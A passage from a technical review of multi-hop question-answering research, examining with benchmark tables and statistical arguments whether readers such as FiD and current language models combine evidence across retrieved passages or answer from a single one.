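The Longformer's lead over the single-paragraph model on HotpotQA is somewhat inflated, because the Longformer trained on the full set while the other models trained on only 20,000 questions. The best model on MuSiQue broke each question into steps, answered them in turn, and scored 49.8.

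Lower scores for restricted models could just mean that MuSiQue is harder. The experiments in which the researchers left out parts of the procedure are more informative:

| Version of MuSiQue | Single-paragraph model | Longformer with all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the two filters | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With a random training and test split | 85.1 | 87.3 |

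Seeing all the paragraphs raised scores by 1.4 points without the filters and by 10.3 points with them. The random split shows how much a model can gain from training on the same single-hop questions, a gain that would have hidden any difference in reading.

The scores by number of steps also fit the calculation above. The step-by-step model scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions with two, three and four steps. If each step succeeded independently about 76 per cent of the time, we would expect 58, 44 and 34. The Longformer scored around 42 regardless of the number of steps, as we would expect from a model that mostly goes straight to the last step.

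MuSiQue did not eliminate shortcuts. When the researchers repeated the filtering with models trained on the finished dataset, about a fifth of the second questions failed. The DiRe score of 37.8 is also high compared with the same type of model's normal score of 47.3. This may be partly because longer chains give the test more splits to try, some of which leave two or three linked facts together.

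A second version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one step, and a model gets credit only if it recognises which copy is answerable. The single-paragraph model dropped from 35.7 to 2.3 F1, and the best multi-paragraph model from 52.3 to 34.8. The single-paragraph model's drop was almost inevitable, since a model that receives only one paragraph cannot tell whether the others are there.

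MuSiQue is still used, for example in *ConRAG* (2026), and newer datasets have borrowed the idea of filtering. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) uses one language model to write questions from several passages and another to reject any question that a single passage could answer. People checked 100 accepted questions from each of two text collections and found that 91 and 85 per cent needed more than one passage. The filter uses only the supporting passages, so a question can pass it and still be easy to guess because no distractor offers a competing answer, like the HotpotQA question about the bonobo.

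### What the test finds in FiD-style readers

Izacard and Grave tested FiD on questions that seldom require composition. In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) trained it on HotpotQA, where it scored 64.4 EM. One of its errors closely resembles the Ostrell Prize example. The question asks for the 2010 population of the Memphis suburb where the Memphis Hustle basketball team is based. One passage places the team in Southaven, and another gives Southaven's population as 48,982. FiD answered 12,430, the population of Lakeland, another Memphis suburb.

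Their own reader, Path-FiD, has the same architecture, but before answering it generates the title of the first supporting passage and the numbers of the relevant sentences, then does the same for the second passage. This raised EM only to 65.8. Path-FiD+, which encodes passages in pairs so that they can interact in the encoder, reached 72.7. This gain is far larger than the half point M3 got from early combination on Natural Questions, plausibly because HotpotQA requires more composition. But Path-FiD+ first runs Path-FiD to pick a starting passage, then pairs that passage with each of the others, so it also benefits from a second pass and a strong hint about where to start.

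Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, ran the DiRe test on FiD, Path-FiD and their own reader, SeqGraph. When a name in one passage has a Wikipedia hyperlink to another passage's article, SeqGraph uses a small network partway through the encoder to pass information along that link. All figures are F1 scores.

| Reader | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, DiRe score | Difference | MuSiQue |
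|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, base | 75.2 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
| Path-FiD, base | 75.7 | 45.5 | 30.2 | 44.9 |
| SeqGraph, base | 77.6 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 47.1 |
| FiD, large | 79.4 | 53.5 | 25.9 | 46.7 |
| Path-FiD, large | 79.0 | 48.8 | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| SeqGraph, large | 81.6 | 45.7 | 35.9 | 56.9 |

Disconnected reasoning could account for about two-thirds of FiD's score at either size, slightly less than the three-quarters for XLNet. For the large SeqGraph, the share was 56 per cent. The share eventually fell, but mainly in readers designed to connect passages, and making FiD larger hardly reduced it.

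The lower DiRe scores of Path-FiD and SeqGraph may partly reflect their output format. Both have to list two supporting passages before they answer. If one of those passages is missing, they have to list a wrong one first, which could make them miss an answer they would otherwise have found.

The MuSiQue scores avoid this problem because all the passages are present. On MuSiQue, the large Path-FiD beat FiD by 7 points, although it did no better on HotpotQA. Since the two have the same architecture, the gain must come from learning to write the supporting titles and intermediate answers. Training on answers alone therefore did not teach FiD everything its architecture allows. This is some of the better evidence for the "not learned" half of the R2-D2 conclusion, at least on multi-hop questions. Writing an intermediate answer also makes the task easier, because the decoder can use that answer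 to find the next passage.

A model's stated reasoning path is not always the one it used to reach its answer. When asked which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964, Path-FiD correctly answered "Dewey Lake Monster" after naming an irrelevant passage about a sea monster as its first step. SeqGraph named both correct passages but incorrectly answered "Bigfoot".

### Training against disconnected reasoning

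*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) tried to reduce shortcuts by changing how a model trains. The method splits each prediction into three parts. The first comes from a single paragraph, with the others replaced by paragraphs from unrelated questions. The second comes from the other paragraphs, with some words in that single paragraph scrambled. The third comes from the intact input. Training adds the three parts together, so the first two can capture whatever a shortcut explains. At test time the model uses only the third part, minus a learned constant.

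The table gives answer F1 on HotpotQA for four models, two of which (DFGN and HGN) were designed for multi-hop questions.

| Model | Normal score, before and after | DiRe score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 |

The remedy did little to lower the DiRe score for answers, which fell by 2 points or less for BERT and XLNet and rose for DFGN. Only HGN had a sizeable fall, and it also lost 2.4 points of normal accuracy.

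The effect was much larger on finding the supporting paragraphs. BERT's DiRe score for naming exactly the right ones fell from 17.3 to 3.7 per cent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of less disconnected reasoning. It could also mean that the model named two paragraphs more consistently, whatever the input. The test leaves out one of the two supporting paragraphs, so a model that always names two will include a distractor and fail.

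### Missing labels and unfamiliar inputs

The test requires labels showing which passages support each answer. HotpotQA and MuSiQue have them, but NQ-Open and TriviaQA don't label which passages are needed together, so the test can't determine whether FiD combines evidence on those two benchmarks, which made it known. For HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues used the paragraph labels because they found the sentence labels too noisy.

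The test also gives a model questions with incomplete evidence, which are rare in training. To check whether this distorted the results, Trivedi and colleagues tested their models unchanged, then after fine-tuning on 1 per cent and on 5 per cent of the test inputs. The results varied only slightly. This makes unfamiliarity with such questions a less likely explanation, but guessing could still affect the results. Suppose a model combines two facts perfectly when it has both, but guesses between two candidate answers when it has only one. It will guess right about half the time, and the test will count many of those correct guesses as disconnected reasoning.

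### Facts the model already knows

A model may also have learned one of the facts in training. If it has learned that the cold war began in 1947, it can connect that date to the passage about India even when the cold war fact is removed from the input. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would unfairly penalise such a model. This matters more for current language models, which have learned far more facts than models had in 2020.

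Closed-book scores give some idea of the problem. A Gemini model scored surprisingly well on HotpotQA without passages, but close to zero on MuSiQue. A low score does not rule the problem out, however. A model might be able to name Namibia's first president from memory but not the second. It would fail the whole question without passages, but it would need only one of the two passages to answer it. MuSiQue's filter does check the first step separately, but it uses a Longformer, and a current model can probably answer many of the first-step questions that the Longformer could not.

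One solution is to ask about events after a model's training. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, generated over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024 and gave them to three 7-billion-parameter models trained on earlier text. Without documents, the models got 28 to 33 per cent right, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On QASC, an older set of science questions, they got 34 to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. With retrieved documents, they answered 65 to 75 per cent of the 2024 questions correctly.

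So using new events largely removes the help a model gets from memory. But a language model wrote each question from a single 200-token chunk, and the retriever returned chunks of up to about 1,000 tokens, so one retrieved chunk could often contain everything needed. The questions may involve several steps of reasoning, but they don't test whether a model can combine passages.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new set of documents and questions about invented facts for every evaluation, so nothing can leak into training data. Researchers can make the questions harder without enlarging the collection, or enlarge the collection without making the questions harder, which helps to separate failures of reasoning from failures of retrieval. The questions were surprisingly hard for the leading models of early 2025.

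*SynthWorlds* (2025) uses parallel collections of documents to separate reasoning from stored knowledge. Performance gaps between the collections remained even when models could retrieve documents or were given the relevant pages. Reading a fact in a passage is evidently not quite the same for a model as already knowing it, so a lower score on invented facts does not by itself show that the model failed to connect them. The drop in performance that Yun and colleagues found after rewriting MuSiQue with invented names is consistent with this.

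Removing facts from an invented world avoids much of this difficulty, because both inputs being compared are equally unfamiliar. In the REALHOP experiment, removing the evidence for one step overturned a right answer 94.4 per cent of the time. If that rate held for two-step questions, at most about 11 per cent of the correctly answered ones could meet the DiRe condition, which requires at least one of the two removals to leave the answer intact. The corresponding share for XLNet on HotpotQA in 2020 was about three-quarters.

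## Experiments that change the passages, and measurements inside the model

NQ-Open and TriviaQA lack the labels that the disconnected-reasoning test needs, but researchers can still edit the passages and see how the reader's output changes. If they replace the answer with a different name in some passages, a reader that answers from one passage should change its output differently from a reader that counts passages.

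### Replacing the answer in some of the passages

Chen and colleagues did this with the large version of FiD and 100 retrieved passages. They kept only questions that FiD had answered correctly and whose answer was an entity such as a person, place, date or number. That left 20 to 30 per cent of NQ-Open questions and about 40 per cent of TriviaQA questions. They then swapped the answer in the passages for a random entity of the same type. For a question about when the Bills, an American football team, last won their division, "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1936 Bills won the AFC East". On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages retrieved for an NQ-Open question mention the answer. They made the swap in 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those passages.

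When the answer was replaced in every passage, FiD gave the original answer only about 2 per cent of the time on NQ-Open, so it was drawing on the passages rather than on memory. When the answer was replaced in a random half of the passages, about as many passages supported the new answer as the original. FiD still gave the original more often, by 52 per cent to 25 on NQ-Open and by 59 to 15 on TriviaQA.

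Chen and colleagues think FiD breaks such ties with what it learned in training. Memory does seem to play a part. On NQ-Open questions whose answers occur in the training data, FiD chose the original answer in 71 per cent of the cases where it gave one of the two answers, compared with 62 per cent on the other questions. But 62 per cent is still well above half, so memory may not be the only reason. An edited passage may also fit its new answer badly. In one case, the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving was randomly replaced with "Heartbreak Hotel".

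The paper gives figures for all four steps on a subset of 448 NQ-Open questions. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Share of passages changed | Original answer (%) | Substitute (%) | Any other answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 51.8 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| 75% | 27.9 | 43.0 | 29.1 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 65.3 | 32.3 |

If FiD based each answer on a single passage, changing a random quarter of the passages would alter that passage a quarter of the time. The original answer should therefore survive in 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of cases when 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the passages are changed. If FiD instead gave every passage an equal vote, the original answer should almost always survive when a quarter are changed and almost never when three quarters are. The measured shares are very close to the single-passage prediction.

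That match is probably partly luck, because the substitute's share doesn't fit as well. At the first step, selection predicts that about 16 per cent (a quarter of 65) of answers would switch to the substitute, but only 6 per cent did. Many more changed to some third answer. The contradictory passages seem to have disturbed the reader in a way that simple selection would not explain. Still, an equal vote fits the figures much worse.

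Chen and colleagues also chose which passages to change by rank. When they changed the top quarter, about four passages, FiD switched to the substitute answer in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a random quarter. Ranking the passages by the retriever's score or by FiD's attention gave similar results. In the reverse test, they left the original answer only in the passages with the most attention.

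| Passages that keep the original | NQ-Open, original (%) | NQ-Open, substitute (%) | TriviaQA, original (%) | TriviaQA, substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 66.4 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 6.0 | 77.1 | 12.7 |

When only one passage contained the original answer and 15 or 20 others contained the substitute, FiD gave the original answer more often than the substitute. Chen and colleagues conclude that FiD relies on a few of the most relevant passages and ignores the rest.

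The figures don't support pure selection of a single passage either. If FiD always answered from the passage with the most attention, leaving that passage intact should nearly always have preserved the answer, but it did so only 41 per cent of the time. Either the passage with the most attention is often not the one FiD answers from, or several passages contribute with very unequal weights, which would be a form of pooling. The experiment doesn't test composition, because each edited passage still contains a complete answer.

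In another test, they left the answer in place and changed the verb, so that the passage read "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". On questions where they had negated every sentence containing the answer, FiD still gave the original answer 71 per cent of the time. When they changed the verb to "will win", it did so 87 per cent of the time. FiD seems to select an answer of the right type near the right words, much as an extractive reader does.

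Current language models also rely mostly on a few documents. Randl and colleagues estimated the influence of each of ten short documents on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Most documents scored about half of what an equal split would give them, while a few scored far higher. Depending on the models and the dataset, the retriever's top-ranked document was not among the three most influential for 16 to 78 per cent of questions.

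But this method can understate how many documents matter. It uses Shapley values, which split the credit for redundant information among the documents that contain it, so if all ten documents gave the same answer, none would stand out.

### Repeating a fact that nothing contradicts

Koopman, with Jonathan Ross and two other researchers, removed disagreements between passages and varied only how often and in what form a fact appeared. They used FictionalQA, a collection of 1,500 documents about 100 invented events, written as news stories, blog posts, social media posts, corporate documents and encyclopedia articles. The models could not have learned these facts in training, and without documents they answered at most 4 per cent of the questions correctly.

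The main experiment used 1,900 questions, each with a supporting document in each of the five genres. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4o could answer correctly from it alone, so no question required combining information from several documents. Four models each received one to five documents, which were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it by another language model, or documents from different genres. The table gives the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

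| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.696 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.801 |

Five copies made a statistically significant difference to only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse. Five paraphrases helped only the smallest model. Documents from different genres helped every model, and each extra document raised scores a little further. With one to five documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.726, 0.808, 0.838, 0.865 and 0.878.

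The table understates the effect of the paraphrases. All four models scored lower with a single paraphrase than with the original document. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.669 with one paraphrase and 0.716 with five. Rewriting probably removed or blurred some of the answers, and having five paraphrases made it more likely that at least one kept the needed detail. A reader that only selects one passage, without combining evidence, could also benefit from the extra paraphrases.

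The researchers checked whether the genre effect came from adding documents that happen to contain the exact answer string. On 252 questions whose documents never give the answer in the expected words, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.417 with one document, 0.429 with five copies of one document, and 0.647 with documents from five genres. They conclude that the benefit comes from the diversity of genres, not from more or better relevant information.

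### Could selection explain the gain from five genres?

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper does not test whether a reader that only selects would gain as much, but its other figures allow a rough check. It reports each model's score with a single document of each genre. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 with social media, 0.697 with corporate documents, 0.766 with news, 0.770 with blogs and 0.846 with encyclopedia articles.

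Every set of five genres includes an encyclopedia article, so Llama-3.1-8B would score about 0.846 even if it ignored the other four documents, compared with its measured 0.878. That accounts for 12 of the 15 points it gained. Gemma-3-12B scored higher with the encyclopedia article alone (0.824) than with all five documents (0.801). Only the smallest model scored much higher with all five documents (0.772) than with the encyclopedia article alone (0.701).

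The same check works for smaller sets. A reader that always answers from the best genre it has received would use the encyclopedia article if there is one, otherwise the blog post, and so on. Averaging over all possible sets of genres gives a prediction for this reader at each number of documents.

| Documents | Predicted from the best genre alone | Measured, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.808 |
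| 3 | 0.815 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.878 |

This crude rule comes within 2 to 4 points of the real model. The true gaps may be about a point larger, because the genre scores come from a larger, slightly easier set of 2,756 questions. But a reader that picked the clearest document for each question, regardless of genre, would do better than the rule and might close the gap.

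So the experiment doesn't establish pooling. That would require running the model on each of the five documents separately and comparing its joint answer with the most common and the most confident of the five separate answers, which the researchers did not do. The paper also gives no genre scores for the 252 questions without the answer string, so the cause of the large gain there remains unclear. The screening removed documents that quote the answer, but some of the remaining ones may still state the fact more plainly than others.

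### What repetition can do when sources disagree

The result for exact copies looks like evidence against pooling, since a reader that adds up support should respond to repetition. But it needn't respond in this experiment. If the prompt holds n copies of a document p and nothing else, the total support for an answer a is

Σ s(a, p) = n · s(a, p)

The support for every answer grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Selection gives the same result, because copies do not change the highest score.

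Repeating a passage p that supports answer x can reveal pooling only if another document r supports a different answer y. Given n copies of p, a reader that selects still compares s(x, p) with s(y, r), while a reader that pools compares n · s(x, p) with s(y, r). If s(x, p) is 0.4 and s(y, r) is 0.6, both readers answer y when there is one copy of p. With two copies, the pooling reader switches to x, by 0.8 to 0.6, and the selecting reader still answers y.

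Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this kind of conflict on 13 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained tables that gave two conflicting values for one detail of an invented person, building or event. The model had to choose one, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally preferred the government's value. The researchers then strengthened the case for the social media value in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved on average.

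| Added support for the social media version | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |

Adding a second copy of the table influenced the models almost as much as adding a second user with their own copy. Adding a second user without another copy had little effect. In both settings with a repeated table, all 13 models switched to the social media version.

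Selection can't easily explain this, because the best single table in favour of each value stayed the same. The models behaved as though they were adding up support per stretch of text instead of per source. In the earlier example of the two years, a sum makes this mistake by counting a copied report twice. A single-passage reader with a sum at the end would make it too, so the result is evidence of pooling but not of composition.

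The models in this test had to pick an option without first writing any reasoning, and Schuster and colleagues caution that other set-ups could give different results. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence the choice weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preference. Fine-tuning worked better, and training Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, while also prompting it to consider the sources, reduced the repetition effect by 78 per cent in the test of government against social media.

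*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) sets documents against the model's own prior view. It uses yes/no questions on disputed topics, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with web paragraphs on both sides. Each model first answered without documents, then received up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, and how many documents it needed on average when it did.

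| Model | Changed, different documents (%) | Changed, paraphrases (%) | Different documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models. If the models selected a single passage, different documents should have changed more, because ten documents give ten chances of a convincing argument, while ten paraphrases repeat roughly the same one. The last two columns help explain this result. Different documents changed answers sooner, often with the first one, and paraphrases caught up later as they accumulated.

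Each comparison used 200 questions, so a difference of 6 or 7 points in one model could be due to chance, although all four differences are in the same direction. In addition, a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were raw web text. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text written by language models, so the paraphrases may have had an advantage besides repetition.

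When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more, the models changed their answers less often, and paraphrases had much less effect. Different documents now had more effect than paraphrases, but only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently, and paraphrases sometimes still had more effect in smaller models. Repetition therefore seems to sway a model less when an explicit document opposes it than when only the model's prior view does.

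This matters in practice because retrieved documents often disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, cite a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. They also gave 100 contentious questions, with documents on both sides, to two small versions of GPT-5.4 and to Qwen3-32B. Between 51 and 54 per cent of the claims in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking for a balanced answer hardly changed this share.

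### Removing one supporting passage or both

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) returned to multi-hop questions, where combining evidence across passages is at least possible. For each question, taken from HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA, they retrieved five passages and asked Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 to answer, list the passages they used, and state their confidence. They then repeated the question after removing one passage, replacing it with a related passage that did not support the answer, or duplicating it.

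Removing or replacing passages clearly lowered accuracy. Duplicating passages usually did not change the answer, as expected when nothing in the prompt contradicts it, but it did affect the models' stated confidence.

Jain and Vedam also removed both supporting passages, which hurt accuracy far more than removing either one. They interpret this as evidence that the model depends on the two passages jointly. But if the questions required both passages, removing either one should hurt accuracy as much as removing both. Since removing both hurt much more, the model must often have answered correctly with only one passage, through a shortcut, a guess or information learned in training.

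The interaction formula from earlier leads to the same reading. Rearranged, it becomes

(loss without both) − (loss without A) − (loss without B) = −(interaction)

When the loss from removing both passages exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each one separately, the interaction is negative, which indicates redundancy. If anything, this result suggests that either passage could often replace the other. That is consistent with the HotpotQA results from the single-paragraph models and the disconnected-reasoning test. In REALHOP's rebuilt questions, by contrast, removing any single fact almost always changed the answer.

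Jain and Vedam also measured how much each change altered the model's behaviour. Their index gives a weight of 0.5 to changes in the list of passages the model reports using, 0.3 to a changed answer and 0.2 to the change in confidence. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, removal and replacement gave an average of 0.61 to 0.63. Some of that is automatic, because if the model had listed two passages and one of them disappears, the list changes by at least half, which alone adds at least 0.25 to the index.

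The index also depends on models reporting correctly which passages they used, and that is doubtful. Naphade prompted Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Its choice was correct on only 26 per cent of 200 questions, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing among about nine documents per question.

### How much attention FiD pays to each passage

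Researchers can read attention weights directly, which seems to let them avoid relying on the model's own reports. They can score a passage by averaging the decoder's attention weights for the first answer token over the layers, the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and the passage's tokens. Chen and colleagues used this score to choose which passages to change.

The substitution experiment somewhat supports treating attention as a measure of relevance, since changing the top quarter of passages by attention had nearly four times the effect of changing a random quarter. But the retriever's ranking, made before FiD reads the passages, did about equally well.

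How selectively FiD attends to passages depends on its training data. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* trained three versions of a base-sized FiD on ten passages per question, with one, two or three of the ten relevant. A passage counted as relevant if it contained an accepted answer and a separate question-answering model could find that answer in it. All three versions were then given the same test sets, with three relevant passages per question. The table shows the share of attention those three passages received in the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers.

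| Relevant passages in training | 3 relevant, 7 irrelevant | 3 relevant, 57 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 56.3% | 21.8% |
| 2 of 10 | 51.9% | 15.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 47.4% | 11.3% |
| Equal attention to every passage | 30% | 5% |

The fewer relevant passages a model was trained on, the more sharply its attention concentrated on the relevant ones. In the first decoder layer, all three versions attended almost equally to every passage, so the selection happened in later layers.

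These learned behaviors affected accuracy. When one of ten passages was relevant, the model trained with one relevant passage scored 69.8 EM on Natural Questions, and the model trained with three scored 53.9. When three passages were relevant, the first model scored 88.6 and the second 93.0. The researchers suggest that the more selective model missed useful information by ignoring some relevant passages.

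They tested this by making all three models divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in the same ratio. The differences in accuracy shrank, so the distribution of attention causes part of those differences.

This is relevant to the "not learned" part of the R2-D2 conclusion. The same architecture can come closer to selecting one passage or to using several, depending on its training data.

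### When many wrong passages outweigh one right one

A model can also attend to the wrong passages. In *RFiD*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2023) describe a question about Disney's Art of Animation Resort. Only one of the 100 retrieved passages was about the resort, while many were about the similarly named Art of Disney Animation. FiD answered "March 16, 2002", a date from the passages about Art of Disney Animation.

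The error looks like a pooling error, in which many weak matches outweighed a single good one. It could also be a selection error, in which just one of the wrong passages outweighed the right one. A single example can't show which it was, but removing the wrong passages one by one would help. The answer should change when one particular passage is removed if FiD was selecting, but only after several are removed if it was pooling.

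Wang and colleagues added a small classifier to help FiD tell such passages apart. It uses the encoder's output for each passage to predict whether the passage contains an accepted answer. The model attaches a learned marker to each passage based on that prediction, and the decoder can attend to the marker. The table gives test results for the large models. The attention ratio compares the average attention to passages with and without an accepted answer string.

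| Model | Natural Questions, EM | Attention ratio | TriviaQA, EM | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 52.8 | 3.82 | 71.9 | 2.17 |
| RFiD, classifier trained but no marker | 53.4 | 4.02 | 72.2 | 2.26 |
| RFiD | 54.3 | 4.41 | 72.6 | 2.52 |

The gain on Natural Questions is 1.5 points, or about 54 questions, from a single training run. The classifier judges each passage without seeing the others, so it adds single-passage information, as a reranker does. FiD evidently could still benefit from better passage selection. The labels depend only on answer strings, so a higher ratio does not always mean more attention to real evidence.

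### Why attention to many passages is not proof of combining them

Widely spread attention does not by itself show that a model combines evidence from many passages. *Context Quality Matters* reports that, with 57 irrelevant passages in the input, the least selective model gave them almost 89 per cent of its attention in the ninth layer, although none of them contained an accepted answer.

A model may have to attend to a passage to reject it. Choosing the best of 100 passages requires some information about all of them, so a decoder that answers from a single passage could still attend to many of them first.

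Redundancy causes a different problem. If 17 passages give the same answer and their tokens have similar vectors, attention produces about the same weighted average whether the decoder attends to all 17 or to just one. Attention spread over all 17 would look like pooling, even though 16 of the passages had added nothing.

A passage can also matter even if it receives little attention. In the Ostrell Prize example, the decoder needs only the winner's name from passage A. Passage A would therefore have a low attention score when averaged over all layers, heads and tokens, although changing the name in it should change the answer. Averaging also hides the order of the steps, which composition inside the decoder depends on.

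A more direct test would trace how the name in passage A affects the model's use of passages B and C. Researchers could change the prizewinner in A from Tolland to Verrell, leave B and C unchanged, and check whether the decoder's attention in later layers moves from Tolland's birthplace to Verrell's. They could then block attention to A in the earlier layers only and see whether the shift disappears. If it did, the content of one passage would be directing how the model uses another, through a mechanism other than selection or pooling. The FiD studies above did not include such a test, and it would have detected little on the questions they used.

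## What a comparison of readers can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence on whether neural reading models combine passages comes from comparing their scores with those of single-passage readers. What such a comparison can show depends on whether the questions need one passage or several. The table lists the explanations that remain possible for each result.

| Result | One passage is enough | The question needs several passages |
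|---|---|---|
| Tie | Both readers select, or the joint reader gains from comparing passages and loses as much to distractors, or the test is too small | The joint reader never learned to compose, or a shortcut or memory gives both readers the answer, or the test is too small |
| Joint reader ahead | It pools or compares candidates, or it is a bigger or better-trained model | It composes, or it pools clues about one answer, or it uses a shortcut that spans passages, or it is a stronger model |
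| Single-passage reader ahead | Distractors interfere with joint reading, or the joint reader has weaker training or a less suitable answer format | A shortcut gives the answer, and distractors or weak training keep the joint reader from using it as well |

The results in the middle column are not evidence for or against composition. The tie that Fajcik and colleagues found on NQ-Open mostly belongs in that column, since a single passage seems to be enough to answer most search queries. Only a lead for the joint reader on questions that need several passages counts in favour of composition, and even that could have other causes.

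### How a few questions disappear in an average

A real benchmark mixes both kinds of question and reports one score. Suppose 3 per cent of its questions need composition, and joint reading raises accuracy on those by 40 points, say from 20 to 60 per cent. If the readers do equally well on everything else, the overall gap is

0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points

Of the 3,610 test questions in NQ-Open, about 108 would need composition, and the joint reader would get 43 more of them right than a single-passage reader. That is a large effect on those questions, but it would raise the overall score by only about 1.2 points, which looks like the difference between two training runs.

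### How large a gap a test can detect

When two readers answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one reader is right, and g the gap between their scores. The difference in score on each question is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance across questions is d − g². This is nearly d when the gap is small, so the standard error of the gap over n questions is about √(d/n).

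A gap counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real gap to pass that mark in 80 per cent of samples, it has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting g = 2.8 × √(d/n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 d / g²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version, which reduces to this one when each answer is either right or wrong. If d is 0.15, a test of 3,610 questions reliably detects only gaps of about 1.8 points or more. Reliably detecting a 1-point gap takes about 11,800 questions, and the 1.2-point gap in the example would need about 8,200.

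The value of 0.15 may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 50 per cent accuracy, d would be about 0.25.

The extractive and generative readers in Cheng and colleagues' UnitedQA may have disagreed even more, since they gave the same answer to fewer than half of the NQ-Open questions. If about 71 per cent of those shared answers were correct, as on EfficientQA, the readers would both have been right on about 36 per cent of the questions. Each scored about 52 EM, so each would have been right alone on about 16 per cent, and d would be about 0.33. This is a rough guess because it mixes two test sets and leaves out questions where the readers gave different but acceptable answers.

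The table shows the smallest gap, in points, that each test set reliably detects.

| Test set | Questions | d = 0.15 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientQA | 1,800 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even with the lowest value of d, the 95 per cent interval around the R2-D2 tie on NQ-Open runs from FiD being 1.3 points worse to 1.2 points better, so the tie is barely compatible with the hidden composition effect in the example. FiD's 3.7-point lead on TriviaQA is far too large to be sampling noise, but a larger sample wouldn't show whether it came from joint reading or from poor tuning of the reader it was compared with.

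Splitting a test set makes small differences between readers even harder to detect. The groups of questions with a duplicate in the training data were only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points, and the R2-D2 readers' scores on them differed by less than that.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gap is 1 point, a test of 3,610 questions with d at 0.15 gives a significant result only when the measured gap exceeds about 1.3 points, so every significant result in the right direction is an overestimate. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 per cent of the improvements in a set of language-processing papers came from comparisons with adequate power. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the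 gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

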